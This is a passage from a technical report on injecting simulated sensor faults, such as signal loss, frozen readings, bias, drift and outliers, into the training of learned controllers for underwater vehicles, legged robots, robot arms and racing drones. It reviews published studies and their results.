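    working = not chance(f)
    last = x + normal(s)
    age = 0
each step:
    if working:
        if chance(p): working = false
    else:
        if chance(q): working = true
    if working:
        last = x + normal(s)
        age = 0
    else:
        age = age + dt
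    y = last
    valid = working
```

Here p is the probability that a loss begins at a given step, q is the probability that it ends, f is the share of time during which readings are lost, and dt is the step length. The policy can receive `valid` and `age` as extra inputs. A freeze is modelled with the same process, except that `valid` stays true and `age` stays at zero, because the sensor appears to send fresh readings.

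For rare outliers, the simulator occasionally adds a second, much larger error of size S:

```
each step:
    y = x + normal(s)
    if chance(p_out): y = y + normal(S)
```

Outliers can disrupt training by distorting the normalization of the network's inputs. If a position normally varies by 2 m and 1% of readings have an extra error with a standard deviation of 200 m, the overall standard deviation rises to 20 m. Ordinary positions then reach the network at a tenth of their usual scale. Clipping extreme values before computing the standard deviation prevents this if the vehicle's software applies the same clipping.

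The engineer also has to decide where to insert the error. If the vehicle's policy receives a Kalman filter's output, the most faithful simulator corrupts the raw readings and runs the same filter. Running the filter for thousands of simulated vehicles takes more computing, so the engineer can instead add Gauss-Markov errors and occasional jumps directly to the estimate. This requires parameters from the real filter, which can be obtained from replayed missions.

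### How often and for how long

The probabilities p and q together determine the share of time lost. A loss continues until an event of probability q ends it, so its mean length is D = 1/q steps. Over a long run, as many losses begin as end. Losses can begin only while the sensor works and end only while it does not, which gives

(1 − f) p = f q, and therefore f = p/(p + q) = pD/(1 + pD).

An engineer who knows the share and the mean length can solve for the onset probability:

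p = f / (D(1 − f)).

At 50 steps a second, a 20-second loss lasts 1,000 steps. For losses to take up 5% of the time, p must be 0.05/(1,000 × 0.95), or about 0.00005. The table compares three mean loss lengths at the same 5% share, for ten-second episodes like those of Roche and colleagues.

| Mean length of a loss | Onset probability per step | Episodes that contain a loss | Time lost if every episode starts with a working sensor |
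|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.00105 | 44% | 4.5% |
| 5 seconds | 0.00021 | 14% | 2.9% |
| 20 seconds | 0.00005 | 7% | 1.1% |

The last column shows why the pseudocode sometimes starts an episode with the sensor already lost. Without that line, long losses would occur much less often in training than the engineer intended. Even with it, training for long losses requires longer episodes. A ten-second episode ends before most 20-second losses do, so the policy rarely has to handle the position error that builds up or the jump when the signal returns.

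This process makes the shortest losses the most common, and half of all losses last less than about 70% of the mean. That may suit losses caused by fish crossing a beam, but not those caused by trenches of similar width. If recordings are available, the simulator can draw the duration of each loss from them instead.

When a vehicle has several sensors, at least one can often be out even if each has a modest fault rate. If each of six sensors is out 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is out 26% of the time. Real losses often have a common cause, such as a steep pitch that affects two DVL beams at once. A simulator that treats these losses as independent will produce too many single losses and too few joint ones.

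### The 2022 quadruped

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) is an influential example of training with unreliable readings. It describes a policy trained for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that maps the ground with laser scanners or depth cameras. The policy receives 208 heights from this map, 52 around each foot, along with measurements of the robot's own body and joints.

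The robot's map was often wrong outdoors. A reflective metal floor appeared as a trench, branches appeared as tall obstacles, and snow sometimes left the map empty. When its feet slipped, the robot misjudged its movement and put new measurements in the wrong place on the map.

To imitate these problems, Miki and colleagues calculated each simulated height as

height reading = terrain height at a shifted point + point error + foot error + episode error + outlier.

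The simulator draws a separate point error for each of the 208 points and a single foot error for all the points around each foot. It redraws both at every step but keeps the episode error the same until the episode ends. Similar errors shift the points sideways. The simulator also divides the terrain into cells and adds a different offset to each, so the error changes when the robot walks from one cell to the next, as it might at the edge of deep snow.

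Three conditions set the sizes of the errors:

| Condition | Share | Main error | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 60% | Small errors of all kinds | A good map |
| Large offset | 30% | Large foot errors | Drift in the robot's estimated position, or soft ground |
| Large noise | 10% | Large point errors | A hidden area or a failed map |

According to the supplement, the simulator picks a condition at the start of an episode and again in the middle. The robot can therefore begin with a good map and lose it while walking.

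Miki and colleagues introduced the difficulties gradually. Training began on flat ground, with harder terrain after 10 epochs, or rounds of training. A factor that scales the noise in the two bad conditions stayed at zero for the first 20 epochs, rose in a straight line, and reached 1 at epoch 100:

c = (epoch − 20)/80, limited to values from 0 to 1.

Real drift in a position estimate produces errors that last much longer than those in the "large offset" condition. The condition's foot errors are the same across neighbouring points but independent from one time step to the next, so at 50 steps a second, averaging over one second would reduce them by a factor of about seven. In this simulator, only the episode errors and the terrain cells produce lasting errors.

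The exact noise is also difficult to reproduce. The supplement defines eight noise parameters but lists only seven values for each condition, and it is unclear whether these values are variances or standard deviations.

### What the policy learned to do

Miki and colleagues trained two policies in turn. A "teacher" learned by reinforcement learning with a perfect map and with facts that no sensor on the robot measures, such as friction. A "student" with only the noisy map then learned to copy the teacher's actions and to reconstruct the true terrain from what it received. The student's memory is a recurrent network, which passes a set of numbers from each step to the next. From this memory and the current readings, it calculates a gate α with values between 0 and 1:

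belief = estimate from memory and all readings + α × features of the current map.

When α is near 0, the map contributes almost nothing directly, and the policy relies on the first term. The student learned from its training data how to set α, without a hand-written rule for when a map is bad.

When the real robot approached a block of soft foam in tests, the policy at first treated the foam as solid ground. After a foot sank in, the policy lowered its estimate of the terrain height and kept the lower estimate after the foot left the ground. With a transparent block, the robot walked as if the ground were flat until it touched the block, and the policy then raised its estimate.

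Miki and colleagues also covered the sensors completely and sent the robot up and down two steps. It bumped into the first riser, adjusted its gait and climbed. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. The policy received random noise in place of the map, which resembles the "large noise" condition from training. If the software had instead kept sending the last good map, the readings would have looked valid, and the training did not include frozen maps.

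The robot could rely on what it sensed through its legs when the map was wrong, because the noise model corrupts only the map. Miki and colleagues describe no added errors in the student's joint readings, body velocity or orientation. An underwater vehicle can do the same only if another sensor measures the same quantity as the faulty one. Touching the ground also lets a walking robot check its map often and directly, whereas a vehicle in open water may go hours without an independent check on its position.

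### What a policy needs to benefit

Simulating faults helps little if the policy cannot recognize them. For an announced loss, the policy can use `valid` or `age`, but the simulated flag should be no better than the real one. If a DVL delivers one reading a second, the vehicle's software cannot detect a missing reading until more than a second after the last one, so the simulator should delay the flag as well. Otherwise the policy will learn to rely on a warning that will come too late at sea.

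To detect a silent fault, a policy needs past readings to compare with its past commands. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* gives its policy five past commands but no past readings. The commands are two steps apart, so at 60 steps a second they reach back only about a sixth of a second. A policy with these inputs could not detect that a speed reading had stayed the same for ten seconds.

Miki and colleagues compared their recurrent student with a feed-forward one, which had no memory between steps. The feed-forward student failed to reconstruct the hidden information, such as friction and contact forces. The gate had a smaller effect. On rough terrain with little noise, the average difference from the teacher's action was 0.69 with the gate and 0.75 without it, although results varied widely between samples.

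Miki and colleagues trained their recurrent network by propagating errors back through only ten steps, or 0.2 seconds. A recurrent network can carry information for longer than that, but this training does little to directly teach it to do so. DVL drift develops over minutes, so a policy may need a longer training window or an input that already summarizes the past, such as a filter's average innovation.

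Many training methods use a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward and is not needed after training. Giving the critic true information can also speed up learning, even though the policy never receives it. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* gives its critic noise-free readings and the true forces of wind and water. In training with faults, the critic could also receive each sensor's true bias and state, which would help it distinguish a bad action from a bad reading.

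Introducing sensor errors gradually prevents the policy from learning early that a sensor is useless. An untrained policy gains little from any reading, and if the first readings are also unreliable, it may settle on behaviour that ignores them. The surface-vessel study also introduces weather gradually, with wind growing between steps 8,000 and 16,000 of training and waves beginning after step 64,000.

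### What fault training costs

The main risk is excessive caution. For example, suppose a vehicle's distance from its target has a standard deviation of 1 m, and the vehicle takes one reading, makes one move and stops. The reading is exact in healthy episodes, but in faulty ones it is a random number with the same standard deviation, unrelated to the position. If the policy cannot tell the two apart, the best fraction of the reading to correct equals the share of healthy episodes.

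When half of the training episodes contain sensor faults, the policy learns to correct for only half of each reading, so it stops halfway to the target even when its sensor is perfect. If the real fault rate is 1%, its typical error is 0.51 m. Training with the correct rate would reduce this error to 0.14 m, and a flag that reliably marks whether each reading is valid would reduce it to 0.10 m. With the flag, the fault rate assumed in training hardly matters, because the policy can treat valid and faulty readings differently.

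When the policy receives no flag indicating a sensor fault, a wrong guess at the fault rate can seriously harm its performance, and field records contain few rates on which to base a guess. Raising the rate in training gives the policy more practice with rare faults, but also optimizes it for conditions in which those faults are more common than they really are. Engineers can limit the damage by testing the policy separately on fault-free episodes and on each type of fault, since a single average could hide a loss in normal performance.

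Some evidence from physical tests suggests that wider variation in simulation can make a controller less accurate, but it concerns dynamics, not sensor errors. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* reports an experiment in which the simulator varied some drag and thruster values by up to 30% instead of 10%. On the real vessel, the average error grew from 0.42 to 0.55 m when following a path and from 0.39 to 0.64 m when holding position. The comparison is based on only three or four runs per policy, and wider variation in sensor errors might have a different effect.

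Miki and colleagues trained a policy on bad maps, and it still made good use of accurate ones. Their robot walked at 1.2 m/s and reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while an earlier controller with no map reached 0.6 m/s and began to fail at 20 cm. This comparison does not measure how much training on noisy maps reduced the robot's speed, which would require training the same policy with a perfect map. Where the map could not show the ground behind an edge, the policy still acted as if the surface continued, so the robot could step off and fall.

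Learning also becomes harder. In Miki and colleagues' training, errors rose steeply and reward fell when the noise and difficult terrain appeared, despite the gradual schedule. Batista and colleagues kept their vessel's drag fixed during training, partly to limit the range of situations. Each added sensor fault widens that range, and combinations of faults widen it further. With 10,000 simulated vehicles in parallel, even a fault that affects 1% of episodes appears about a hundred times in each round, so rarity is less of a problem than the need for longer episodes and memory.

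## Simulated experiments that inject faults into learned controllers

In a simulator, researchers can corrupt one sensor at a time, run the controller hundreds of times and compare the results with fault-free runs, without risking a vehicle. The results depend heavily on whether the controller's training included the fault.

### A benchmark from 2020

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues released software that adds common real-world difficulties to standard simulated tasks. Two of these difficulties are sensor faults. A "stuck" sensor freezes, repeating its last value for a number of steps. A "dropped" sensor loses its signal and delivers a default value instead.

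Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, while varying how likely each fault was and how long it lasted. The four tasks were swinging up a pole on a moving cart and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. They ran each algorithm for 30,000 episodes with five random seeds and averaged the scores of the last 100 episodes.

Both faults significantly lowered the final scores. Adding inputs of pure random noise did far less harm. The algorithms still reached their best scores on three of the four tasks, although learning sometimes took a little longer. A network can learn to give such inputs no weight, but it cannot ignore a sensor that is usually right and sometimes stuck, because it needs the correct readings.

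Dulac-Arnold and colleagues evaluated each policy under the conditions it had trained in, so these agents had up to 30,000 episodes to adapt to the faults. The agents' scores therefore don't show what happens when a policy trained on idealized readings first encounters a fault. When the researchers changed the length of the pole or the friction of the ground after training, the policy often failed completely, but they didn't run a similar test with sensor faults.

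### Practised and unfamiliar faults

The two kinds of test measure different things. In the earlier example, a vehicle reads a biased sensor once and makes one move. A policy trained without the bias treats the reading as correct and has a typical error of 1 m, while a policy trained with the bias moves half as far and has an error of 0.71 m.

A policy trained under the fault has an error of 0.71 m, which further training cannot reduce because the reading does not contain the missing information. A policy trained without the fault has the full 1 m error when tested under it. Fault training therefore reduces the error by 0.29 m, and measuring that reduction requires testing both policies.

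*MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025) tested training with signal loss on simulated robot arms. At each step, there is a fixed probability that the simulator replaces all 39 numbers in the observation with zeros. The study compared policies that have a memory with policies that act on the current observation alone, using 100 test episodes for each of three seeds. One type of memory is a simple recurrent network, which the paper calls a state-space model. The other is an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns what to keep and what to forget. The table gives success rates.

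| Task | Policy | All readings arrive | 80% arrive | 50% arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | State-space memory | 95% | 45% | 9% |
| Slide a plate | No memory | 46% | 24% | 1% |
| Press a handle | State-space memory | 82% | 62% | 7% |
| Press a handle | No memory | 39% | 20% | 1% |
| Close a drawer | State-space memory | 54% | 58% | 62% |
| Close a drawer | LSTM memory | 72% | 72% | 66% |
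| Close a drawer | No memory | 64% | 55% | 37% |

When half the observations arrive, MEMBOT keeps up to 80% of its peak performance on the drawer task, which is the figure given in the abstract. On the other two tasks, the best policy keeps less than a tenth. Memory also helped when no readings were missing, so part of its advantage is unrelated to signal loss. On the plate task with 80% of readings, the policies with and without memory both kept about half of their normal success rate.

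The collapse at 50% is surprising, because each loss is independent and most gaps are very short. On average the last valid observation is one step old, and it is five or more steps old only about 3% of the time. Holding the last reading would have given the policy nearly current information, but Noronha and Liang did not include that comparison. Much of the collapse may therefore come from the inserted zeros and from a memory that learned to compensate for them poorly. They trained each policy for only 100,000 steps and acknowledge that this may have been too few. Their method includes random masking during training, but they list training with different rates of loss as future work, so it is unclear how much practice the policies had with missing observations.

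### Noise in training, an offset in the test

The most direct comparison of noise with a constant offset comes from robot manipulation. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot hand to fit two objects together, such as a cap and a marker pen. The policy receives the angles of the hand's 22 joints and the position and direction of both objects, which a camera would estimate on the real hand. During training, the simulator adds a new Gaussian error to each object's position at every step, with a standard deviation of 1 cm along each axis. None of the observation errors listed in the paper stays constant through an episode.

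Pei and colleagues then tested the finished policies with increased zero-mean noise, and separately with the usual noise plus an offset that stayed the same for the whole episode. They measured the reward for bringing the two parts into the right relative position. The results for the marker task were as follows.

| Condition | Reward | Share of the normal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Normal test | 1,280 | 100% |
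| Noise of 3 cm | 964 | 75% |
| Usual noise plus an offset of 3 cm | 671 | 52% |
| Separate policy without object positions | 338 | 26% |

The offset reduced the reward by almost twice as much as the noise did. The noise acts on three axes, so its typical length was about 5 cm. If the 3 cm is the offset's total length, the offset did more harm despite being smaller.

Performance, measured by reward rather than success rate, stayed above 60% at 3 cm of noise in the tasks with a bottle and its cap and a syringe and its plunger. In the syringe task, the policy kept using the object positions even when larger offsets pushed its reward below that of a policy that received none.

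Averaging explains much of the difference. The policy receives 15 readings a second and has a recurrent memory, so averaging one second of readings could reduce 3 cm of noise to 0.8 cm if the objects stayed still, but it would leave a 3 cm offset unchanged. The policy did not fail completely, perhaps because the joint angles also indicate where the objects are. Pei and colleagues suspect that the policy's memory of past joint angles makes it robust.

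The effect of an offset also depends on which measurements it shifts. A misaligned camera would shift the measured positions of both objects by a similar amount, leaving the measured distance between them nearly correct. An error in only one object's measured position would misalign them.

The real hand's tracking software can also cause a fault that these tests leave out. When it loses an object, it repeats the last accepted position for up to 120 frames, or four seconds at 30 frames a second. The software marks these repeated positions as less reliable, but the policy does not receive this mark, and the listed training errors include no frozen positions.

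Fan, Flynn and colleagues (2026) ran a test that comes closer to navigation. In *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing*, they trained a simulated four-legged ANYmal robot to reach a target across stepping stones and gaps, with infrared sensors in its feet to measure the distance to the ground. They added Gaussian noise to the joint angles during training, but in the test they instead added the same constant to every joint reading.

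The experiment tested the same policy with two sources for the distances from the feet to the ground. One source was the foot sensors, and the other was a calculation that located each foot from the joint angles and looked up the ground below it in a perfect map. Each condition had 1,000 attempts, and an attempt counted as successful if the robot ended within 0.5 m of its target.

The two sources worked equally well without an offset in the joint angles. As the offset grew, success fell much faster with the map, even though the map itself was perfect. If a leg is 0.5 m long and the hip angle is wrong by 0.05 radians, the calculated foot position is wrong by 2.5 cm, so the policy receives the height of the wrong piece of ground. A compass bias similarly corrupts accurate velocities from an underwater vehicle's Doppler velocity log (DVL).

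Fan and colleagues also tested errors in the robot's estimated velocity. In this test, the robot built its map from simulated depth cameras and used the estimated velocity to shift older parts of the map. Independent velocity errors add up to a random walk, so white noise in the velocity became drift in the map. The researchers raised the noise to four times the usual training level of ±0.1 m/s and ±0.2 rad/s. Success seems to have dropped by 51.7 percentage points with the map and by 24.3 with the foot sensors, although the paper's wording is ambiguous.

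These tests compare two sensor arrangements, not noise and an offset of equal size, so they cannot confirm the ratio that Pei and colleagues found. Fan and colleagues did include faults in training for the real robot. They measured how often the foot sensors returned no reading at different distances and angles, then trained the policy with constant offsets, noise, delays of a few steps and missing readings replaced by zeros. At the start of each episode, the simulator drew the severity of each fault between zero and an upper limit, so the policy also trained with healthy sensors.

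### Blank frames and frozen frames

A program that receives no new camera image can pass on a blank one or repeat the old one. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) tests both faults on a simulated arm that moves a can into a bin. The arm's policy, which was trained on demonstrations rather than rewards, takes in new images every two control steps and predicts a sequence of future commands. These sequences overlap, so most commands have seven or eight predictions, and the software normally executes their weighted average.

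When two consecutive images out of every seven were blank, the arm's success rate fell from 100% to 51%. With three blank images it fell to 12%, and with four the arm never succeeded. The rate fell by at most 8 percentage points when the camera froze for the whole burst, when motion blurred the images, or when an object partly blocked the view.

The large difference fits the equation for a freeze. Two images span only four control steps, during which the scene hardly changes, so the old image is still almost correct. A blank image is wrong immediately and is probably unlike any image the policy was trained on. The hold-last convention is therefore the better choice for a gap this short.

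The result doesn't extend to long gaps in DVL readings. During a twenty-second gap, a vehicle may turn or change speed, which would make the last measured velocity badly wrong. Jiang did not test freezes of that length.

Jiang also tried replacing the average of the overlapping predictions with their median. If five predictions for a speed command are 0.10 m/s and two made from blank images are 0.80 m/s, the average is 0.30 m/s but the median is 0.10 m/s. Using the median raised success from 51% to 69% with two blank images and from 12% to 18.5% with three. The gain was limited because a policy that receives a blank image often predicts a command that is wrong but not extreme, which the median cannot filter out.

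Neither method helps against an error that all the predictions share. If a bias raises every prediction by 0.05 m/s, the average and the median both rise by 0.05 m/s. Jiang proves that this holds for any method of combining predictions whose output shifts by the same amount as its inputs when they all shift equally. Consistent with the proof, the arm succeeded in 19% of runs with either method when a deliberately misleading patch in the scene affected all the predictions in nearly the same way.

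The proof also covers monitors that raise an alarm when a policy's predictions disagree with one another. Such a monitor cannot detect a constant bias, because the bias leaves the differences between predictions unchanged. Like a drift detector, it needs an independent reference to detect the bias.

### Rejecting surprising readings

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, let the controller select which sensors to ignore. They used DreamerV3, which learns a world model, a network that predicts how the situation will change after each action. The model estimates the situation once from its memory alone and again after processing the new readings. The difference between the two estimates, called surprise, plays a similar role to the innovation in a Kalman filter.

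When surprise is unusually high, the program ignores some sensors and uses the combination that produces the least surprise. Zollicoffer and colleagues hid random sensors during training to prepare the model for missing inputs.

Their driving experiments come close to testing how a policy trained with noise copes with other faults. In the CARLA simulator, they corrupted up to five inputs with Gaussian noise, glare, random changes in brightness and contrast, or lag. Lag reuses old images for several steps, so it combines delay with short freezes. They tested four agents on stopping at a sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road, with 15,000 steps for each plotted result.

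| Agent | Practice during training | Result as more sensors failed |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Clean readings | Steepest decline, often to scores near or below zero |
| Augmented | Gaussian noise | More stable under moderate Gaussian noise, but noticeably worse as failures intensified |
| Random masking | Hidden sensors, with no way to choose which to ignore | Scores varied less, but glare and lag still did harm |
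| Surprise-based | Hidden sensors, with rejection during the test | Highest scores, with some decline under lag |

Training with noise therefore helped most against the fault that the noise resembled. Hiding sensors during training was not enough either, because the policy still needed a way to identify which sensors had failed.

The driving agent's inputs were unusually redundant. At least one always worked, and four of the seven available were versions of the same overhead map. An underwater vehicle typically carries one DVL, so if it fails, the program has no second velocity sensor to select.

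Zollicoffer and colleagues also tested a version for agents with one sensor. It reconstructs each image with the world model and rejects the image if the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average. The agent then acts on the model's predictions until it accepts an image again. This agent outscored the alternatives. The share of corrupted images affected the scores more than the severity of the corruption.

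The single-sensor driving tests did not include lag. The rejection rule would probably miss a frozen image, because it rebuilds each image without using the model's memory, and an old but sharp image looks normal on its own. None of the tests included bias or drift. The multi-sensor version could also miss a slow drift, for the same reason that innovation gating does.

### An underwater planner and a self-driving car

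Shafer and Gal (2026), in *Towards End to End Motion Planning and Execution for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, tested an underwater policy on sensor errors that were absent from its training. They trained two networks in the HoloOcean simulator to steer a vehicle around large obstacles. The first network takes camera and sonar images and the vehicle's motion, and twice a second chooses a nearby point to aim for. The second converts that point into thruster commands ten times a second. In training, the sensor readings contained no noise, and the simulator supplied the true position and velocity.

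The test added Gaussian white noise to the readings, with standard deviations of 0.1 m for position, 0.05 m/s for the DVL and 0.012 m/s² for the accelerometers. The table gives the number of successes in 20 attempts, with goals either in areas used for training or in new areas.

| Goal area | Training area, no noise | Training area, noise | New area, no noise | New area, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
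| Near the cube | 20 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Behind the cone | 19 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Near the cylinder | 20 | 20 | 2 | 5 |

The noise made almost no difference, though it seemed to help near the cylinder in the new area, where the vehicle often got stuck. Shafer and Gal suggest that random disturbances sometimes freed the vehicle, but the increase from two successes to five could be chance. The samples are generally small. A policy that fails one time in ten would still succeed in all 20 attempts about 12% of the time.

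Some of the errors were also very small. The noise in orientation was 0.0001 radians, or about 0.006°, but a compass can easily be wrong by a degree. The accelerometer figure seems to be a mistake. Shafer and Gal calculate it from a noise density of 4 mg/√Hz and a bandwidth of 10 Hz, which would give 0.12 m/s², ten times the value they used.

More importantly, the test included no bias, drift, signal loss, freeze or outliers. The position reading always stayed centred on the truth, as a GPS reading might, but GPS does not work under water. At 0.5 m/s, the longest route, about 27 m, would take 54 seconds. If the vehicle had used dead reckoning on that route, with ten DVL readings a second, white noise of 0.05 m/s would typically have caused a position error of 0.12 m, while a constant bias of the same size would have caused 2.7 m. In training, the vehicle earned its reward for reaching a goal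 by coming within 1.9 m of it. The noise would hardly have mattered, but the bias could have made the vehicle miss the goal or hit an obstacle that its camera and sonar did not detect in time.

Fault injection is more common for conventional driving software. *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (2025) tests Autoware, an open-source system with separate modules for perception, planning and control. The researchers drove a simulated car through city routes in CARLA and altered the sensor messages before they reached Autoware. They injected severe noise and what they call "silent" failures, in which the data stop completely. Despite their name, silent failures are announced faults as this report uses the term.

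Faults in the gyroscope and the laser scanner were the most serious and often led to erratic driving and collisions. Autoware tolerated faults in the accelerometers and the satellite receiver well, probably because a car can locate itself by matching laser scans to a map and can measure its speed at the wheels. A submerged vehicle that has lost its DVL depends on its accelerometers for velocity and has no laser map to fall back on, so the same ranking may not hold under water.

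Autoware's result also provides little evidence about how a learned policy would respond to faults. In a modular system, engineers decide which sensor serves which purpose, and a fault spreads through connections that they can inspect. How much a learned policy relies on each sensor depends on its training, so two policies with the same inputs could react differently to the same fault.

The table shows which faults occurred in the tests of learned controllers. "Practised" means the tested policy had trained with that kind of fault, and "unfamiliar" means it had not. The entry for Zollicoffer and colleagues refers to the agent trained with Gaussian noise.

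| Study | White noise | Bias | Drift | Signal loss | Freeze | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dulac-Arnold and colleagues | Practised | – | – | Practised | Practised | – |
| Noronha and Liang | – | – | – | Practised | – | – |
| Pei and colleagues | Practised, but larger in the test | Unfamiliar | – | – | – | – |
| Fan and colleagues | – | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar, in the map | – | – | – |
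| Jiang | – | – | – | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | – |
| Zollicoffer and colleagues | Practised | – | – | – | Unfamiliar | – |
| Shafer and Gal | Unfamiliar | – | – | – | – | – |

The only underwater study in the table tests just white noise. None of these studies trains an underwater policy on Gaussian noise and then tests it separately on signal loss, freeze, drift and outliers. Shafer and Gal's set-up would need little change for such a test, since it already alters the readings between the simulator and the policy.

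## Tests on physical vehicles

Researchers choose when a fault begins and ends in a simulator, but on a physical vehicle faults also arise from the vehicle's own motion, and a poor response can cause a crash. Researchers have reported how learned controllers handled unreliable readings on two racing drones flown indoors and on two small underwater robots in a pond and a pool. The unreliable readings in all four cases came from cameras, inertial sensors or added noise, not from acoustic sensors.

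### Swift: training on recorded drift

In 2022, a quadcopter called Swift raced three human champions around an indoor course with seven gates and laps of 75 m. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that it won 15 of the 25 races. Four of its ten losses were collisions with a gate.

The racing drone Swift located itself by visual-inertial odometry, which follows features from one camera image to the next and combines their movement with readings from an inertial measurement unit (IMU). At racing speed the images blurred, the software lost the features, and the position estimate drifted severely. To correct the drift, a neural network found the corners of the gates in the images. Because the drone had a map of the gates, each detection gave it a position that did not depend on the odometry. A Kalman filter used these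 positions to estimate the drift and its rate of change, then subtracted both from the odometry's estimates.

The filter could correct the drift only when the camera detected a gate, so Kaufmann and colleagues also prepared the policy for errors in the estimate:

1. They trained a policy in a simulator with perfect readings for 100 million steps.
2. They flew it around the real track for about 50 seconds in three runs. External motion-capture cameras supplied the true position to the policy, while the drone recorded its own estimates.
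3. They subtracted the true values from the estimates, which gave the errors in nine quantities: three components each of position, velocity and orientation.
4. They fitted a statistical model called a Gaussian process to each of the nine errors.
5. They drew new errors from these models, added them to the simulator's readings and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.
6. They flew the finished policy with onboard sensors only.

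A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. In this case each curve gives the error as a function of the drone's true state z, and the covariance of the errors in two states is

k(z, z′) = σ_f² exp(−½ Σᵢ (zᵢ − z′ᵢ)² / Lᵢ²),

plus a term for noise. The length Lᵢ sets how far quantity i has to change before the error becomes largely unrelated. Before the model is fitted to data, two states that differ by one such length have errors with a correlation of 0.61, and at three lengths the correlation is 0.01. The error therefore changes smoothly as the drone moves, much like Gauss-Markov drift, except that it depends on the drone's state and not on elapsed time. If the real odometry went wrong in a certain turn, the simulated odometry tends to go wrong there too.

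The published formula adds the noise variance to every pair of states. Taken literally, that would give each curve a constant bias. For white noise, the term should apply only when z and z′ are the same reading.

### How much the error model helped

Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three other controllers in simulation. One was a policy trained on perfect observations and simple physics. Another was trained with domain randomization of both observations and physics. The third planned the fastest possible path in advance and followed it with a conventional controller. In a simulator with simple physics and perfect observations, all four finished, and the planned path gave the fastest lap. When the simulator used the sampled errors, more realistic physics or both, none of the other three completed a lap. Swift finished in every setting, with slightly slower laps.

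Kaufmann and colleagues call this comparison "not entirely fair" because only Swift had used data from the real track. They therefore gave the other controllers the same error model and repeated the test with simple physics and sampled errors. All three got further around the track than before, but only Swift completed it reliably.

The repeated test still favoured Swift in two ways. The other controllers received the model's predictions, while Swift's training also accounted for the uncertainty in those predictions. Swift had trained on errors from the same model that generated the test errors. To find out whether the correlation of the errors mattered, or only their size, the researchers would have needed to train another copy of Swift on white noise with the same variance. The domain-randomized policy comes closest to that, but its training also varied the physics.

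Swift's policy has no memory, so it cannot estimate drift from past readings. It can still learn to limit the harm from drift, for example by passing closer to the middle of each gate. The reward also encouraged the policy to keep the next gate in view, which gave the Kalman filter more chances to correct the position estimate. But the simulated errors did not depend on where the camera pointed, so the simulator could not reproduce this benefit.

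Motion capture steered the drone while the errors were recorded, so a wrong onboard estimate could not change its path. Kaufmann and colleagues checked whether this mattered by recording new errors while the finished policy flew on onboard estimates, then training it again. In simulation, the two versions differed by 0.09 m in their distance from the gate centres and by 0.02 seconds in lap time. For this drone on this track, errors recorded without feedback were apparently good enough for training.

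The method needs an accurate record of the true position, and the errors it learns are specific to the track, the drone and its sensors. *Self-Supervised Monocular Visual Drone Model Identification through Improved Occlusion Handling* (2025) describes the external motion-capture system as a limitation, and *On Your Own* (2025) presents a racing system that does not need motion-capture data for fine-tuning. For an underwater vehicle, a tracking ship would take the place of motion capture, as in the Oslo fjord trial.

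### MonoRace: a filter that handles the faults

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the software of a drone that won the time trial at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and beat three human champions in a knockout contest. The drone had one camera and an IMU, and it raced without motion capture at any stage because the organizers had banned it. It flew two laps through 11 gates in 16.56 seconds and reached 28 m/s.

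Its policy is a small network that turns the estimated state into motor commands 500 times a second. The simulator varied thrust, drag and other physical properties during training, mostly by 40–50%, but Bahnam and colleagues describe no errors in the state the policy received. They acknowledge that the policy relies on a perfect state estimate, although the real one is always uncertain. The state estimator therefore had to provide the protection against sensor faults.

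The accelerometers could measure up to 16 g. The drone's thrust reached only about 7 g, but vibration and noise pushed the readings past the limit. When saturated, the sensors often gave inconsistent values instead of the ideal reading of exactly 16 g, which software could easily recognize. The resulting errors made the Kalman filter diverge within moments.

Bahnam and colleagues added a check that compares each acceleration reading with a prediction from a model of the drone. The model uses the rotor speeds and the drone's estimated motion. The program smooths both accelerations in the same way, so that they have the same delay, and then tests whether

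‖a_model − a_IMU‖ > 22 m/s².

If the check rejects the measured acceleration, the Kalman filter uses the model's acceleration on all three axes. It also raises its uncertainty about position and orientation, which gives the camera more influence. This resembles innovation gating, except that the program replaces the rejected reading. The check is meant for large errors, so an error of 20 m/s² would pass and change the estimated velocity by 2 m/s in a tenth of a second.

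The policy that won the time trial, called M17, completed two of its four flights without this correction and all three of its flights with it. Saturation caused both crashes. The sample is too small to prove much by itself, because if two crashes fell at random among seven flights, both would be among the four uncorrected ones 29% of the time. Bahnam and colleagues got better evidence by rerunning the estimator on the crash logs. The uncorrected version computed a wrong path, while the corrected one followed the drone's real path into the gate. This replay can show that the estimate improved, but it can't show whether the policy would have avoided hitting the gate.

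### Corrupted images and real crash rates

The drone's camera also failed under high thrust, when its long cables bent and touched other electronics. The interference filled parts of the images with coloured bars or shifted them. In ten recorded flights, between 8% and 75% of the images were corrupted. One drone completed both laps with half of its images damaged.

Three steps kept most of the image corruption from affecting the position estimate. The gate-detection network found no gates in the corrupted areas, so those areas produced no measurements. A geometric test then discarded corners that did not fit the expected shape of the gates. Finally, the Kalman filter rejected positions too far from its prediction. In effect, the system treated a corrupted image as a known signal loss, and the filter used inertial data until a good image arrived.

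Two of the ten flights ended in a crash. In one, the camera failed completely. In the other, 75% of the images were corrupted, and the drone flew more than 25 m without a valid image. It passed one gate and hit the next. At its top speed, the drone covers 25 m in 0.9 seconds, so it was probably without vision for only a second or two.

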